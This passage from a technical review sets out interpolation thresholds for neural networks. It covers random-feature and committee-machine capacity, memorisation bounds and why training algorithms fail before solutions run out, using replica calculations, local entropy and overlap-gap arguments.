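With the data fixed, narrower networks lie directly above wider ones in the diagram. Adding examples to a fixed network moves it along a straight line from the origin with slope D/N. For D/N = 0.52, this line starts inside the satisfiable region and meets the boundary at P/D = 2. Drawing the same number of examples from a source with fewer latent variables moves the network to the right.

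Changing only the number of latent variables can also determine whether a network can fit every training example. Suppose a network has 1,000 binary weights and 1,000 training examples, or one example per weight. If the examples have far more than 1,000 latent variables, the labels are effectively random and no perfect fit exists, because one example per weight exceeds the threshold of 0.833. If they have 500 latent variables, the threshold is 1.045 and perfect fits exist.

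Requiring a margin lowers the threshold. At eight examples per latent variable (P/D = 8) and 0.5 examples per weight, Baldassi and colleagues find solutions with margins of up to 0.847, so the threshold for that margin at this P/D is 0.5 examples per weight.

### Why random labels ignore the ratio

Gerace and colleagues attribute the rise of the threshold to correlations, which make the data easier to separate. For real-valued weights, the correlations that matter are those between the features and the labels. Keeping the same features but replacing the labels with coin tosses makes R² zero and the threshold 2 for any D/N. Cover's count gives the same threshold without assuming a Gaussian model.

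A linear activation is an exception. If N is larger than D, all the feature vectors lie in a D-dimensional subspace, so the network can fit only 2D examples with random labels, or 2D/N per weight. A nonlinear activation makes the units beyond D useful for memorising random labels, but it also limits the network's fit to teacher labels.

With binary weights, the limit of one example per weight still holds for random labels at any D/N. But correlated features cannot be replaced with independent ones when the weights are binary, so the precise value of 0.833 is reliable only when the features are effectively independent, as they are when D is much larger than P.

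### Orthogonal features

The threshold also depends on how evenly the first layer covers the latent space. If N = D and the entries of F are independent Gaussians, the eigenvalues of FFᵀ/D spread from 0 to 4. A latent direction with an eigenvalue of 0.1 barely affects the hidden units, while one with an eigenvalue of 3 affects them more than necessary. An orthogonal F, scaled to keep the average size of the units' inputs the same, gives every direction an eigenvalue of 1.

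Even coverage is the better choice because the unexplained share of a direction, ν/(ν + λ), falls quickly when the eigenvalue λ is small and slowly when it is large. Equal eigenvalues therefore give the lowest average for a given total. If N is at least D, every eigenvalue is N/D, and the formula for the unexplained share becomes

x = νδ/(1 + νδ).

If N is smaller than D, at most N eigenvalues can be nonzero. Orthogonal features make all N of them equal to 1, so R² = (N/D)/(1 + ν).

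With sign units and orthogonal features, the thresholds calculated from these formulas are 2.35 at D/N = 2, 3.12 at 1, 3.94 at 0.5, 5.20 at 0.25 and 7.85 at 0.1. The gain over a Gaussian F is largest near D = N, at 18%. With 200 latent variables and 200 hidden units, orthogonal features raise the threshold from 529 examples to 624. The gain shrinks to 5% at D/N = 0.1, because with many units per latent variable even a Gaussian F covers all directions fairly evenly. At D/N = 10 the two thresholds agree to two decimal places, because a few random directions in a large space are almost orthogonal.

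Gerace and colleagues found the same advantage for orthogonal features.

### Label noise

So far the teacher has labelled every example by the exact sign of s. Label noise limits the benefit of a wider layer, because adding hidden units cannot recover information that the latent variables do not contain.

If the teacher adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.325 to s before taking the sign, 10% of the labels change, mostly for inputs near the decision boundary. The noisy signal shares 90.5% of its variance with s, so every R² is multiplied by 0.905. If a random 10% of the labels are instead flipped regardless of the input, the general threshold formula of Montanari and colleagues still applies, because it covers labels that depend on the signal probabilistically.

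| Labels (sign units, Gaussian F) | D/N = 1 | D/N = 0.1 | Limit as D/N → 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact sign of s | 2.64 | 7.49 | none |
| 10% changed by noise in the signal | 2.55 | 4.77 | 5.93 |
| 10% flipped at random | 2.33 | 2.89 | 2.99 |

At D/N = 1 the layer already hides half of the teacher's signal, so adding a little label noise changes the threshold only slightly. At D/N = 0.1 label noise is the main source of contradictory labels. As with a plain linear classifier, random flips make the training set harder to fit than errors near the decision boundary do.

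Noise also changes how the required width grows with the data. Without noise, the threshold rises with P/D, so the number of weights can grow more slowly than the number of examples. Noise puts an upper limit on the threshold, so the width must eventually grow in proportion to P. For a million examples with 10,000 latent variables, noise in the signal raises the required width from 121,000 to about 190,000 units, and random flips raise it to more than 330,000.

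## Trained hidden layers: activation, width and parameter count

When training also adjusts the hidden weights, the output is no longer a linear function of the weights, so neither Cover's count nor the explained share gives the threshold. Most exact results concern committee machines, two-layer networks that combine their hidden units' outputs with fixed weights of +1 or −1, so training changes only the hidden layer. Here K is the number of hidden units, d is the number of inputs, and N is still the number of trainable weights, so α = P/N as before.

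### The tree committee machine

In the tree version, each hidden unit reads its own group of d/K inputs. With 1,000 inputs and 10 units, the first unit reads inputs 1 to 100, the second reads 101 to 200, and so on. Every input has exactly one weight, so N = d. The output is

f(x) = (a₁σ(v₁) + … + a_Kσ(v_K))/√K,

where v_k is the weighted sum of unit k's inputs, scaled to variance 1, and σ is the activation function. Half of the signs a_k are +1 and half are −1, so that the network favours neither label. If σ(v) = v, this is an ordinary linear classifier.

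The separate groups make the threshold calculable when K is large. Take two weight settings whose overlap is q in every unit. For a random input, the two values of v_k are Gaussians with correlation q. Each network's output is a sum of K independent terms, so by the central limit theorem the two outputs are also jointly Gaussian when K is large. Their correlation is

ρ(q) = (Δ(q) − Δ(0))/(Δ(1) − Δ(0)),

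where Δ(q) is the average of σ(v)·σ(v′) over Gaussians v and v′ with correlation q. Annesi and colleagues show that the calculation is then the same as for a linear classifier, except that ρ(q) replaces q wherever the examples enter. If all solutions have the same overlap, the entropy at zero margin is

φ = ½·[q/(1 − q) + ln(1 − q)] + α·E[ln H(√(ρ/(1 − ρ))·z)],

where z is a standard Gaussian and H(u) is again the probability that a standard Gaussian exceeds u. The first term measures how much room the weights have, and the activation does not affect it. The second is the cost of the examples.

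The function ρ measures how similarly two solutions behave when their weights are similar.

| Overlap of the weights, q | Linear, ρ | ReLU, ρ | Sign, ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.986 | 0.91 |
| 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.9998 | 0.991 |

A nonlinear activation makes the outputs differ more than the weights do, which helps the network to fit more examples.

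### A first estimate and its error

Near the threshold, the solutions have almost shrunk to a point and q approaches 1. For activations without jumps, 1 − ρ is then about s·(1 − q), where

s = E[σ′(v)²]/Var[σ(v)]

is the mean squared slope of the activation divided by its variance. The largest terms in the entropy add up to

(1 − α/(2s))/(2(1 − q)),

and they cancel at α = 2s, which is the first estimate of the threshold. For ReLU the slope is 0 half of the time and 1 the other half, so its mean square is 1/2. The variance is 0.341, so s = 1.467 and the estimate is 2.934 examples per weight.

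*Activation function dependence of the storage capacity of treelike neural networks* (Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan, 2020) derives this formula for a general activation and proves that s is at least 1, with equality only for a linear activation. The bound follows from writing σ as a sum of Hermite polynomials, which are uncorrelated for Gaussian inputs. Then s is the average of their degrees, weighted by each polynomial's share of the variance. A linear activation has only degree 1, so the capacity is Cover's value of 2, and a quadratic activation has only degree 2, which raises the capacity to 4.

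The estimate is too high because it assumes replica symmetry, which for ReLU breaks at 1.72 examples per weight, before the threshold. Allowing two overlaps lowers the estimate, and Annesi and colleagues extended the calculation to the limit of infinitely many overlaps.

| Activation | One overlap | Two overlaps | Exact threshold | One overlap is valid up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 2.934 | 2.664 | 2.650 | 1.721 |
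| tanh | 2.356 | 2.306 | 2.305 | 1.753 |
| erf | 2.451 | 2.375 | 2.373 | 1.720 |
| swish | 2.424 | 2.386 | 2.384 | 1.806 |

Swish, v/(1 + e^(−v)), is a smooth relative of ReLU. The first estimate is 11% too high for ReLU but only 2% to 3% too high for the other three activations. With two overlaps, the error is at most about half a percent. All four thresholds are higher than the linear classifier's threshold of 2, by at most a third.

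"Exact" here means exact within the replica method, which does not provide a proof. Stojnic has published arguments that the replica estimates for tree machines are rigorous upper bounds.

### Reading the threshold from the pressure

The equations become hard to solve numerically as q approaches 1, which is exactly where the threshold lies. Annesi and colleagues avoid this by tracking a quantity that diverges there in a predictable way, the reduced pressure

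p = −(1/α)·∂φ/∂κ.

It measures how fast the entropy of solutions falls as the margin κ that every example must meet increases. The name comes from a comparison with packed spheres. Each example acts as an obstacle in the space of weights, and a larger margin makes the obstacles bigger, which is like shrinking the space available to a particle.

Close to the threshold, the volume of solutions is so small that even a tiny increase in the margin removes most of it. If this volume shrinks as a power of the distance to the threshold, then φ contains a term proportional to ln(α_c(κ) − α). The derivative of this term with respect to κ is proportional to 1/(α_c − α), so 1/p falls linearly to zero as α approaches α_c.

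The researchers solved the equations with 100 levels of overlap at several densities below the threshold, plotted 1/p against α, and extended the line to 1/p = 0. For ReLU, it gets there at α = 2.650. Nobody has proved that the relationship is linear, but the numerical solutions follow a straight line closely.

### What the activation changes

As with random features, the scale of the activation matters only when the margin κ is not zero. The first estimate then becomes s times Gardner's capacity for the linear classifier at a margin of κ/√Var[σ(v)]. ReLU outputs have a standard deviation of 0.58, so a margin of 1 is as demanding for them as a margin of 1.71 is for a linear classifier. At a margin of 1, the estimate is 0.37 examples per weight for ReLU and 0.52 for a linear activation. Scaling the ReLU outputs up to variance 1 would make the ReLU estimate the higher of the two.

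Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan also consider sparse inputs, in which most entries are zero. As the inputs become sparser, the first estimate for tanh and erf falls to 2, because the hidden units receive small values and a smooth activation is nearly linear near zero. The estimate for ReLU does not change, because ReLU has a kink at zero and so stays nonlinear however small the values are.

Sign units behave differently because the sign function jumps. For sign units, 1 − ρ is proportional to √(1 − q) instead of 1 − q, so both s and the first estimate are infinite. An arbitrarily small change of weights can flip a hidden unit whose input is close to zero, and a wide layer has many such units for every example. Physicists found in the 1990s that the capacity grows without limit as the layer widens, in proportion to √(ln K). Going from 100 hidden units to 10,000 raises √(ln K) by only 41%.

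Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan prove that the smoothness of the activation determines whether the replica estimate of the capacity stays finite at infinite width. It stays finite if the activation has no jumps and has a slope almost everywhere, and if both the activation and its slope have a finite mean square. The tree machine is also a model of a neuron with branches, and they suggest that if the branches respond in all-or-nothing spikes, the neuron's capacity could keep growing with the number of branches.

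Steeper smooth activations raise capacity less than the first estimate suggests. For a Hermite polynomial of degree k, the first estimate is 2k, but with two overlaps the capacity grows more slowly than the logarithm of k. A high-degree polynomial oscillates rapidly, which breaks the set of solutions into many separate pieces.

### Fully connected hidden layers

In most networks every hidden unit reads every input, which gives N = Kd weights. Nishiyama and Ohzeki (2024), in *Solution Space and Storage Capacity of Fully Connected Two-Layer Neural Networks*, calculated the capacity of this version for random labels, when the layer is wide but still much narrower than the input. In the notation of random features, where μ₁ is the linear coefficient of the activation and μ_*² the variance of the remainder, the first estimate is

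α = 2·(E[σ′(v)²] − μ₁²)/μ_*².

This is the tree formula with the linear part of the activation removed from both the numerator and the denominator. The linear parts of the hidden units add up to a single linear classifier with only d weights. It can fit about 2d random labels, a negligible share of the αKd examples, so its contribution is noise for the others. Typical solutions cancel this contribution because their hidden weight vectors, multiplied by the signs a_k, have a correlation of −1/(K − 1) with one another, which makes them sum to zero. Nishiyama and Ohzeki call this a division of labour, and they measured the same correlation in networks they trained on random data.

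| Activation | Tree, one overlap | Tree, two overlaps | Fully connected, one overlap | Fully connected, two overlaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 2.934 | 2.664 | 5.504 | 3.812 |
| erf | 2.451 | 2.375 | 7.223 | 4.186 |
| quadratic | 4 | 3.375 | 4 | 3.375 |

In the two-overlap calculation, a fully connected ReLU network fits 43% more random labels per weight than a tree does. A quadratic activation has no linear part to cancel, so connecting all the inputs doesn't increase the number of labels it can fit per weight. The calculated values for full connection drop sharply from one overlap to two, which suggests that the exact values are even lower, but nobody has carried this calculation as far as Annesi and colleagues did for the tree.

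In a fully connected network, swapping two hidden units with the same output sign leaves the function unchanged, so every solution has many copies. For ReLU, the copies belong to one connected region of solutions up to about 0.90 examples per weight, and to separate regions above that. For erf, they separate abruptly at 4.14. Nishiyama and Ohzeki trained networks with 10,000 weights to check their results. The ReLU networks stopped fitting random labels at about 2.5 examples per weight, which is compatible with a threshold of up to 3.8 but does not test it.

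### Does the number of parameters predict the threshold?

For all these committee machines with smooth activations, the threshold is a fixed number of examples per weight, and that number depends on the architecture. Counting parameters therefore gives the right order of magnitude. Montanari and Zhong (2022), in *The Interpolation Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, asked whether this also holds for regression with arbitrary real-valued targets, in a network that stays close to its random starting weights.

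If the hidden weights w_k change by small amounts b_k, the output changes by approximately the sum over the hidden units of

σ′(w_k·x)·(b_k·x).

This is linear in the Kd entries of the b_k. For ReLU, the slope σ′ is 1 when the unit is active and 0 otherwise, so the features are K copies of the input, and each hidden unit switches one copy on or off. As in linear regression, each target gives one equation, so an exact fit requires Kd to be at least P.

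Having Kd ≥ P does not by itself guarantee a fit, because the Kd features all come from the same d inputs. If the activation were linear, the K copies would be identical and the network could fit only d targets. Montanari and Zhong prove that with nonlinear activations such as ReLU, the equations are solvable with high probability once Kd exceeds P by a factor of some power of log(Kd). Their result is for random inputs on a sphere, and P may grow like a power of d. In simulations with 20 inputs and ReLU units, the training error dropped sharply to zero as Kd/P passed 1, which suggests that the logarithmic factor is an artifact of the proof.

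The proof uses the P × P matrix of inner products between the examples' feature vectors. If this matrix has no zero eigenvalue, a solution exists for every set of targets. When P is between d and d², up to logarithms, the matrix's smallest eigenvalue is close to the variance of σ′, which is 1/4 for ReLU. The switching of the hidden units gives each example's feature vector a component of its own, as the remainder of the activation does in a random-features classifier.

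If the labels are uniformly random and binary, and only the sign of the output matters, Cover's formula for the same Kd features gives a capacity of two examples per weight, provided the feature vectors are in general position. A fully connected ReLU network whose weights can vary freely may fit more, since the replica estimate is as high as 3.8 examples per weight.

### Why an upper limit needs a margin

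Montanari and Zhong also prove a limit in the other direction, for coin-toss labels and Gaussian inputs. Suppose each hidden unit's weight vector has length at most L, the output weights have a root mean square of at most L, and the network must get more than half of the labels right (by some fixed fraction) with a margin of δ. Then P can be at most a constant times

Kd·log(Ld/δ).

The argument resembles the one that limits binary weights to one random label each:

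1. Round every weight to a grid fine enough that the outputs change by less than δ. The number of grid values per weight is a power of Ld/δ, so each rounded weight holds a number of bits proportional to log(Ld/δ).
2. The number of rounded networks is therefore exponential in Kd·log(Ld/δ).
3. Any one of them, chosen before the labels are known, does clearly better than chance with a probability that is exponentially small in P.
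4. If P is much larger than Kd·log(Ld/δ), practically none of the rounded networks succeeds. A network that succeeded with margin δ would still succeed after rounding, so none exists.

With 1,000 inputs, L = 10 and δ = 0.01, the logarithm is about 14. The bound shows that the capacity cannot grow much faster than the number of weights, but it does not give the threshold itself because the constant in front is unknown.

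If neither the weights nor the margin is bounded, the number of parameters does not in general limit how many examples a network can fit. With a sawtooth activation, a fixed number of hidden units can fit any number of points in general position. A very large weight makes the output oscillate so fast that some value of the weight gives the right sign at every point. Such a fit is fragile, since a tiny change in the input reverses the label.

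### Quadratic networks, where extra width adds nothing

A network can also have far more weights than its functions need. *The Nuclear Route* (Erba, Troiani and colleagues, 2025) studies regression with quadratic units, where the output is the sum of the hidden units' squared weighted sums. Apart from a constant, the output is x·Sx, where x is the d-dimensional input and S is a symmetric d × d matrix that the weights determine. S has about d²/2 independent entries, so hidden units beyond the first d add weights but no new functions. The natural measure is therefore P/d², where P is the number of training examples, rather than the number of examples per weight.

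The matrix S must also have no negative eigenvalues, because the output is a sum of squares. In the experiments that Erba and colleagues analyse, a teacher network of the same kind with m hidden units produces the targets, with some noise. Let t = m/d. For very weak noise, the threshold is

P/d² = (1 + 2t − t²)/4 if t is below 1, and 1/2 if t is at least 1.

When noise swamps the teacher's signal, the threshold falls to 1/4. With 100 inputs, the network can therefore fit about 2,500 random targets, 3,400 from a teacher with 20 hidden units, and 5,000 from a teacher with 100 or more. These numbers are the same for a student with 100 hidden units and one with 10,000. (If there is no noise at all, the teacher's own matrix always fits, and the threshold marks the point where it becomes the only fit.)

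A count of free directions reproduces the formula:

1. Without the condition on eigenvalues, S has d²/2 free entries and could fit d²/2 targets.
2. The condition halves this for random targets, to d²/4.
3. Close to the teacher's matrix, small changes cannot produce negative eigenvalues in the m directions that the teacher uses. The condition restricts only the block of S that covers the other d − m directions, which has (1 − t)²·d²/2 entries.
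4. Halving only that block leaves d²/2 − (1 − t)²·d²/4, which equals (1 + 2t − t²)·d²/4.

An earlier conjecture put the threshold at d(m + 1) − m(m + 1)/2, roughly the number of parameters that describe the teacher. For a teacher with t = 0.1, this gives 0.095·d² examples, fewer than the network can fit even when the targets are random. Erba and colleagues conclude that the conjecture is wrong when m grows in proportion to d.

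The role of structure in the targets carries over to classification, but the numbers do not, because each example here imposes an equation. In ordinary linear regression the threshold is one example per weight whatever the targets are. Here it depends on the teacher only because the eigenvalue condition is an inequality, and, as with the linear classifier, inequalities conflict less when the targets follow a rule.

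The limit on useful width also carries over. If the output signs are ±1, a quadratic classifier is a linear classifier in the products x_i·x_j. There are about d²/2 of these products, so by Cover's count the classifier can fit at most about d² random labels at any width. The estimate of 3.375 examples per weight for a fully connected quadratic network exceeds this limit when K is above about 0.3·d, so it can hold only for layers much narrower than the input, the case Nishiyama and Ohzeki calculated.

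### Any labels and any points

The thresholds so far describe typical cases, with random inputs and labels. Computer scientists more often ask for a guarantee that covers every case. *Memorization Capacity of Invariant Convolutional Neural Nets* (2026) defines a model as able to memorise P samples if it can fit any P points with any assignment of labels. The two thresholds differ even for a linear classifier with N weights, which can fit random labels on about 2N points but can fit every labelling of at most N points, and of fewer for some arrangements of points.

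A two-layer ReLU network with 2P + d parameters can fit any values at any P distinct points in d dimensions. *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth* (2026) cites this result. In a simple construction, all the hidden units share one direction, which takes d weights and is chosen so that the P points have different positions along it. Each point has its own hidden unit, which switches on just before that point's position. This takes P offsets and P output weights. The output weights are set in order along the direction, each so that the network gives the right value at that unit's point. The units for later points are still off at earlier points, so they don't change the values already fitted.

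The construction uses two weights per example, whereas a tree machine with ReLU units fits 2.65 random labels per weight. It is also fragile, because the closest two of P random positions on a line are typically about 1/P² apart, so with a million points the function may need slopes of the order of 10¹².

When the points are in general position, the guarantees are closer to the typical case. According to Montanari and Zhong, Baum proved in 1988 that a two-layer network with K hidden units can fit every labelling of at least Kd such points in d dimensions, or about one example per weight. Bubeck and colleagues later showed that 4⌈P/d⌉ ReLU units are enough to fit arbitrary real targets on P points, or about four weights per example.

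Deeper networks can fit the same number of examples with fewer weights. *The Cost of Robustness* (2025) states a theorem of Vardi and colleagues for points of bounded length that are at least a minimum distance apart. A ReLU network only 12 units wide, with a depth of order √P up to logarithms, can fit any labels on them. Including the first layer, it has about d + √P weights, so the number of examples per weight grows without limit as P grows. Related work shows that, for evenly spaced points and a fixed number of classes, a network of width W and depth L can fit P points if W²L² is at least of order P. At that minimum, the network has about W²L weights, or P/L, so a network ten times deeper needs about a tenth as many.

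These deep networks store many labels in the digits of a single weight, and successive layers extract the labels. P arbitrary binary labels contain P bits, so √P weights must hold about √P bits each. For a million examples, that is a thousand weights of about a thousand bits each, whereas computers normally use 32 bits or fewer per weight. With weights of ordinary precision, the number of random labels a network can fit is again at most proportional to its number of weights.

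| What varies | Network | Number of weights |
|---|---|---|
| random inputs, random labels | tree machine, ReLU | P/2.65 are necessary and enough |
| random inputs, any real targets | two layers, near the starting weights | P are enough, up to logarithms |
| any distinct points, any labels | two layers, ReLU | 2P + d are enough |
| any separated points, any labels | deep and narrow, ReLU | about d + √P are enough |

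The Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension of a classifier is the largest number of points, placed as favourably as possible, for which it can produce every labelling. The threshold for random labels is at most twice this dimension. A linear classifier reaches this bound, with a dimension of N and a threshold of 2N.

Yoshino calculated with the replica method that the capacity per weight grows exponentially with the number of layers in networks that have as many outputs as hidden units in a layer. Nishiyama and Ohzeki use the inequality to show that this exponential growth cannot apply to networks with a single output, because the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension per weight of such networks grows no faster than a power of the number of layers.

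### Structured data

A network size that guarantees a fit for any labels must be large enough for the hardest ones, so it can be far larger than a particular data set requires. Suppose the examples labelled +1 form M tight clusters, and a plane can separate each cluster from all the examples labelled −1. One hidden unit per cluster can detect whether an input is on the cluster's side of its plane, and the output is +1 if any unit responds. For inputs with d features, this takes about M·(d + 1) weights, however many examples each cluster contains. With 10 clusters and 1,000 features, about 10,000 weights are enough.

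These bounds are called instance-specific because they depend on the geometry of the particular data set, not only on P. *Memorization Capacity of Invariant Convolutional Neural Nets* traces one such approach to a 2024 paper. The cluster example has no interpolation threshold, like a linear classifier that learns from a linear teacher.

Data with a limited number of latent dimensions, labelled by a teacher that the network can only partly express, fall between the clusters and the random labels. The explained share gives the threshold for such data when the hidden layer is random, but no such formula exists yet for a trained hidden layer. Nishiyama and Ohzeki suggest that their calculation could be extended to the hidden manifold model, which would show how the ratio of latent dimension to width affects a network that learns its own features.

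## Why training fails before solutions run out

The data and the architecture alone determine whether any setting of the weights fits the training set, but whether training finds such a setting also depends on the loss, the initial weights and the training time. The algorithmic threshold is the constraint density above which known polynomial-time methods stop finding perfect fits. It cannot exceed α_c, and in many models it is lower. Between the two thresholds, perfect fits exist but nobody knows a practical way to find one.

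### Problems without a gap

For a linear classifier with real-valued weights and a margin of zero or more, the two thresholds coincide, because a linear program finds a perfect fit whenever one exists. The program requires y·f(x) ≥ 1 for every example and does not limit the length of the weights. Any separating weights meet this requirement when scaled up enough, so the program has a solution exactly when the data are separable.

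Gradient descent on the logistic loss also works, because this loss is convex in the weights and therefore has no poor local minima where descent could get stuck. Each misclassified example adds at least ln 2 to the loss. If the data are separable, the loss can fall arbitrarily close to zero, and once it is below ln 2, every example is classified correctly. The same holds for a random-features classifier with real-valued weights.

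Training does not always find a typical solution. In *How abundant are good interpolators?*, Chen and El Alaoui (2026) study linear classifiers with many more weights than examples. They prove that all but an exponentially small fraction of the perfect fits have nearly the same error on new inputs. They also calculate that, for a wide range of settings, gradient descent and a linear program find fits with lower error than this. We therefore can't predict which solutions a method will reach just by counting them, and this matters more when the weights are binary.

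### Isolated solutions and dense regions

With weights of ±1, almost every perfect fit is isolated, so a method that changes a few weights at a time gets no obvious signal that it is approaching one. This alone would suggest that binary weights are untrainable at any density.

*Online Algorithms Cannot Find Isolated Perceptron Solutions* (Li and Schoenbach, 2026) describes an efficient algorithm by Jo and Lee that trains a perceptron with binary weights to fit nearly every large set of random labels below 0.327 examples per weight. The algorithm is online, meaning that it sets the weights one at a time and never revises them. It chooses each weight using the corresponding feature's value in every example. No online algorithm works above 0.367 examples per weight, although solutions exist up to 0.833.

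Physicists proposed an explanation in 2015: an exponentially small share of the solutions lies in large, dense regions, and efficient methods find those. Abbe, Li and Sly have since proved that such a region exists at low constraint densities. The other half of the explanation is that methods do not find the isolated solutions, and Li and Schoenbach prove this for online algorithms:

1. Suppose the algorithm has fixed all but the last few weights. Two solutions that agree on all the fixed weights differ in only a few places, so they cannot both be isolated. At most one choice of the remaining weights therefore gives an isolated solution.
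2. The algorithm must get every remaining sign right, although it sees the remaining features one at a time.
3. These features are statistically interchangeable. An algorithm that succeeds must therefore do no better than a rule that chooses each remaining sign as if its feature came next.
4. The signs that such a rule chooses are rarely the only ones that work.

The probability that an online algorithm outputs an isolated solution tends to zero as N grows, even if the algorithm has unlimited memory and computing time. The best known result is weaker for stable algorithms, whose output changes little when the training data change a little. Gong, Huang, Li and Sellke proved that such algorithms find isolated solutions with probability at most about 0.84.

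### Where the dense regions break up

Solutions with a large margin have many other solutions near them. With 10,000 binary weights on sign units, 5,000 examples and 625 latent variables, P/N = 0.5 and P/D = 8. Each feature is ±1, so flipping one weight changes every score by exactly 0.02. The largest margin at these ratios is 0.847, so a solution with that margin still fits every example after any 42 flips. It therefore has more than 10¹¹⁶ other solutions within 42 flips, whereas a typical solution stops fitting every example after even one flip.

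Baldassi and colleagues use this to locate the local-entropy transition α_LE, the constraint density at which the large dense regions break up. The local entropy of a solution is the logarithm of the number of other solutions at a given distance from it, per weight, where distance is the share of weights that differ. They calculate it with the replica method in three steps:

1. Choose a margin and take a typical solution among those that have at least this margin. This is the reference.
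2. Calculate the local entropy around the reference at each distance, counting all solutions with zero margin or more.
3. Check whether the local entropy rises steadily as the distance grows from zero. If it does, the reference lies in a dense region that extends over large distances. If it dips, the reference is isolated or belongs to a small cluster.

When there are few training examples per parameter, solutions with zero margin are isolated, those with a small positive margin can lie in small clusters, and those above some critical margin lie in a large dense region. Adding examples shrinks the range of margins for which solutions lie in that region. At α_LE, even the solutions with the largest margin have a dip in local entropy around them.

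At two examples per latent variable, the local entropy around the maximum-margin solution rises steadily with distance when there are 0.8, 0.85 or 0.9 examples per weight. A dip first appears at about 0.906, the estimate of α_LE, while solutions exist up to about 1.045. With 2,000 examples and 1,000 latent variables, the dense regions therefore appear at about 2,210 binary weights, while the first perfect fits appear at about 1,914.

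This method probably underestimates α_LE slightly, because some other solution could still lie in a large dense region even when the typical maximum-margin solution does not. Baldassi and colleagues expect the difference to be too small for their simulations to detect.

### What solvers find

Baldassi and colleagues tested four training methods on the binary random-features model with 201 latent variables and 603 examples, while varying the number of weights:

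- Simulated annealing is a random search that aims at typical solutions.
- Focusing belief propagation passes messages between weights and examples to estimate how often each weight is +1 among the solutions, and gradually concentrates on the densest region.
- SBPI (stochastic belief-propagation-inspired learning) is a simple and fast approximation of focusing belief propagation.
- BinaryNet adapts stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each step from a few examples, to weights of ±1.

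None of the four methods found a perfect fit above α_LE. Increasing the system size hurt simulated annealing more than the other three. Another method could still succeed, and the thresholds are blurred in systems with a few hundred weights, but these methods failed where the theory predicted.

The second test, with 10,005 examples from 2,001 latent variables, used a committee machine with real-valued weights. Each of its nine sign units took a separate ninth of the features as input, and the output was their majority vote. The sign function has no useful slope, so for stochastic gradient descent the researchers replaced it with a smooth curve that they made steeper during training. With fewer than about 3,600 weights, or more than about 2.8 examples per weight, this method and a version of focusing belief propagation each solved fewer than half of the data sets.

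Baldassi and colleagues did not calculate α_c for this machine, so the size of any gap is unknown. The evidence for a gap comes from the solutions that stochastic gradient descent found. In networks with about 3,600 weights, solutions reached from different starting weights still had an average overlap far below 1. In a convex problem, the set of solutions shrinks towards a single point at the threshold, so the overlap would approach 1. The training error also changed little under small random changes to the weights, though it changed more in these networks than in larger ones.

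Training methods land in dense regions partly because of the loss. The usual training losses reward larger margins, whereas an error count treats a barely correct example the same as a safely correct one. In *On the robustness of noisy solutions in non-convex neural networks*, Malatesta, Passalacqua and Zecchina (2026) study the effect of preferring larger margins. They weight each solution by the product of s^γ over all examples, where s is the amount by which an example is on the correct side. With γ = 2, one example with s = 0.001 multiplies a solution's weight by one millionth. Their calculation indicates that when γ is above 1, a solution drawn with these weights is no longer isolated.

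### Overlap gaps

Local entropy describes the solutions but does not prove that a method must fail. Mathematicians use a related idea for such proofs. A problem has the overlap gap property if no two solutions have an overlap in some intermediate range, so that any two are either close together or far apart. This rules out stable algorithms:

1. Suppose a stable algorithm solves nearly every training set at some constraint density.
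2. Start from one training set and replace its data little by little until it is an unrelated training set.
3. The output changes only slightly at each step, so its overlap with the first output moves gradually from 1 to the low value expected for unrelated problems.
4. At some step the overlap must fall in the forbidden range, which is a contradiction.

The two outputs in the last step solve different training sets, so the proof also needs a gap between solutions of related problems. Benedetti and colleagues note that this stronger gap appears at the same density as the ordinary one. They list approximate message passing, low-degree polynomials and Langevin dynamics (a noisy form of gradient descent) among the kinds of algorithm that are stable in various problems.

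A stronger version considers groups of m solutions in which every pair has the same overlap. Larger groups are harder to find, so the density at which they disappear can only fall as m grows. A lower density rules out stable algorithms over a wider range. With binary weights and random labels, Malatesta and colleagues put the overlap gap at about 0.784 examples per weight, close to the local-entropy estimate of about 0.77 and below α_c = 0.833. Their figure is an upper estimate, because they assume replica symmetry, which makes the calculated density wrongly rise again for larger groups.

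The overlap gap property concerns all pairs of solutions, not just typical ones. Annesi and colleagues point out that the binary classifier has a gap between typical solutions at every positive density, while the overlap gap property seems to begin only near 0.77. The rare dense regions account for the difference.

An overlap gap does not rule out every efficient method. In XOR-SAT, a satisfiability problem whose clauses are linear equations, the solutions form separate clusters, yet Gaussian elimination always solves the problem efficiently. Elimination is not stable, since changing one equation can change the whole solution. It is unclear whether Jo and Lee's online algorithm is stable, so Li and Schoenbach needed a different kind of proof.

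### A classifier with a gap at every density

The two thresholds can be far apart, as in the square-wave perceptron, whose output alternates between +1 and −1 in bands. In the limit of narrow bands, solutions exist up to one random label per weight, but Benedetti and colleagues show that an overlap gap exists at every positive ratio of labels to weights.

A counting argument explains why. When the bands are very narrow, two settings that differ in even a small fixed fraction of their weights give unrelated answers, so a group of m such settings fits all P random labels with probability 2^(−mP). There are 2^N choices for the first setting, and the others add little to the count if they must lie close to it. The average number of groups that fit is therefore about 2^(N−mP), which is below 1 when α = P/N is above 1/m. At α = 0.1, for example, no group of 11 solutions exists at such overlaps.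 For any α above 0, a large enough m gives a gap.

Benedetti and colleagues also ran reinforced approximate message passing, which pushes each weight's estimate towards +1 or −1 as it runs, on classifiers with 4,000 weights. The number of steps it needed grew without limit as the density approached a certain value. With bands of width 1.5, this value agreed with the calculated density for the overlap gap, but with somewhat narrower bands the algorithm failed at a lower density. They suggest the discrepancy might come from the calculation, which again assumes replica symmetry.

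### Allowing a few errors

The algorithmic threshold rises if a method may leave some training examples misclassified. Malatesta and colleagues ran reinforced message passing on 60 sets of random labels with 8,000 binary weights. The share of successful runs fell sharply at a density that increased with the permitted error rate. The calculated overlap gap also moves to higher densities, because dense regions of settings with a few errors remain after the dense regions of perfect fits have disappeared.

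If a teacher with binary weights labels the examples, finding a perfect fit becomes hard and then easy again as data are added. The last column below refers to known efficient methods.

| Examples per weight | Perfect fits | Can training find one? |
|---|---|---|
| below 1.15 | exponentially many, some in a dense region | yes |
| 1.15 to 1.25 | the teacher and many isolated ones | no |
| 1.25 to 1.49 | only the teacher | no |
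| above 1.49 | only the teacher | yes |

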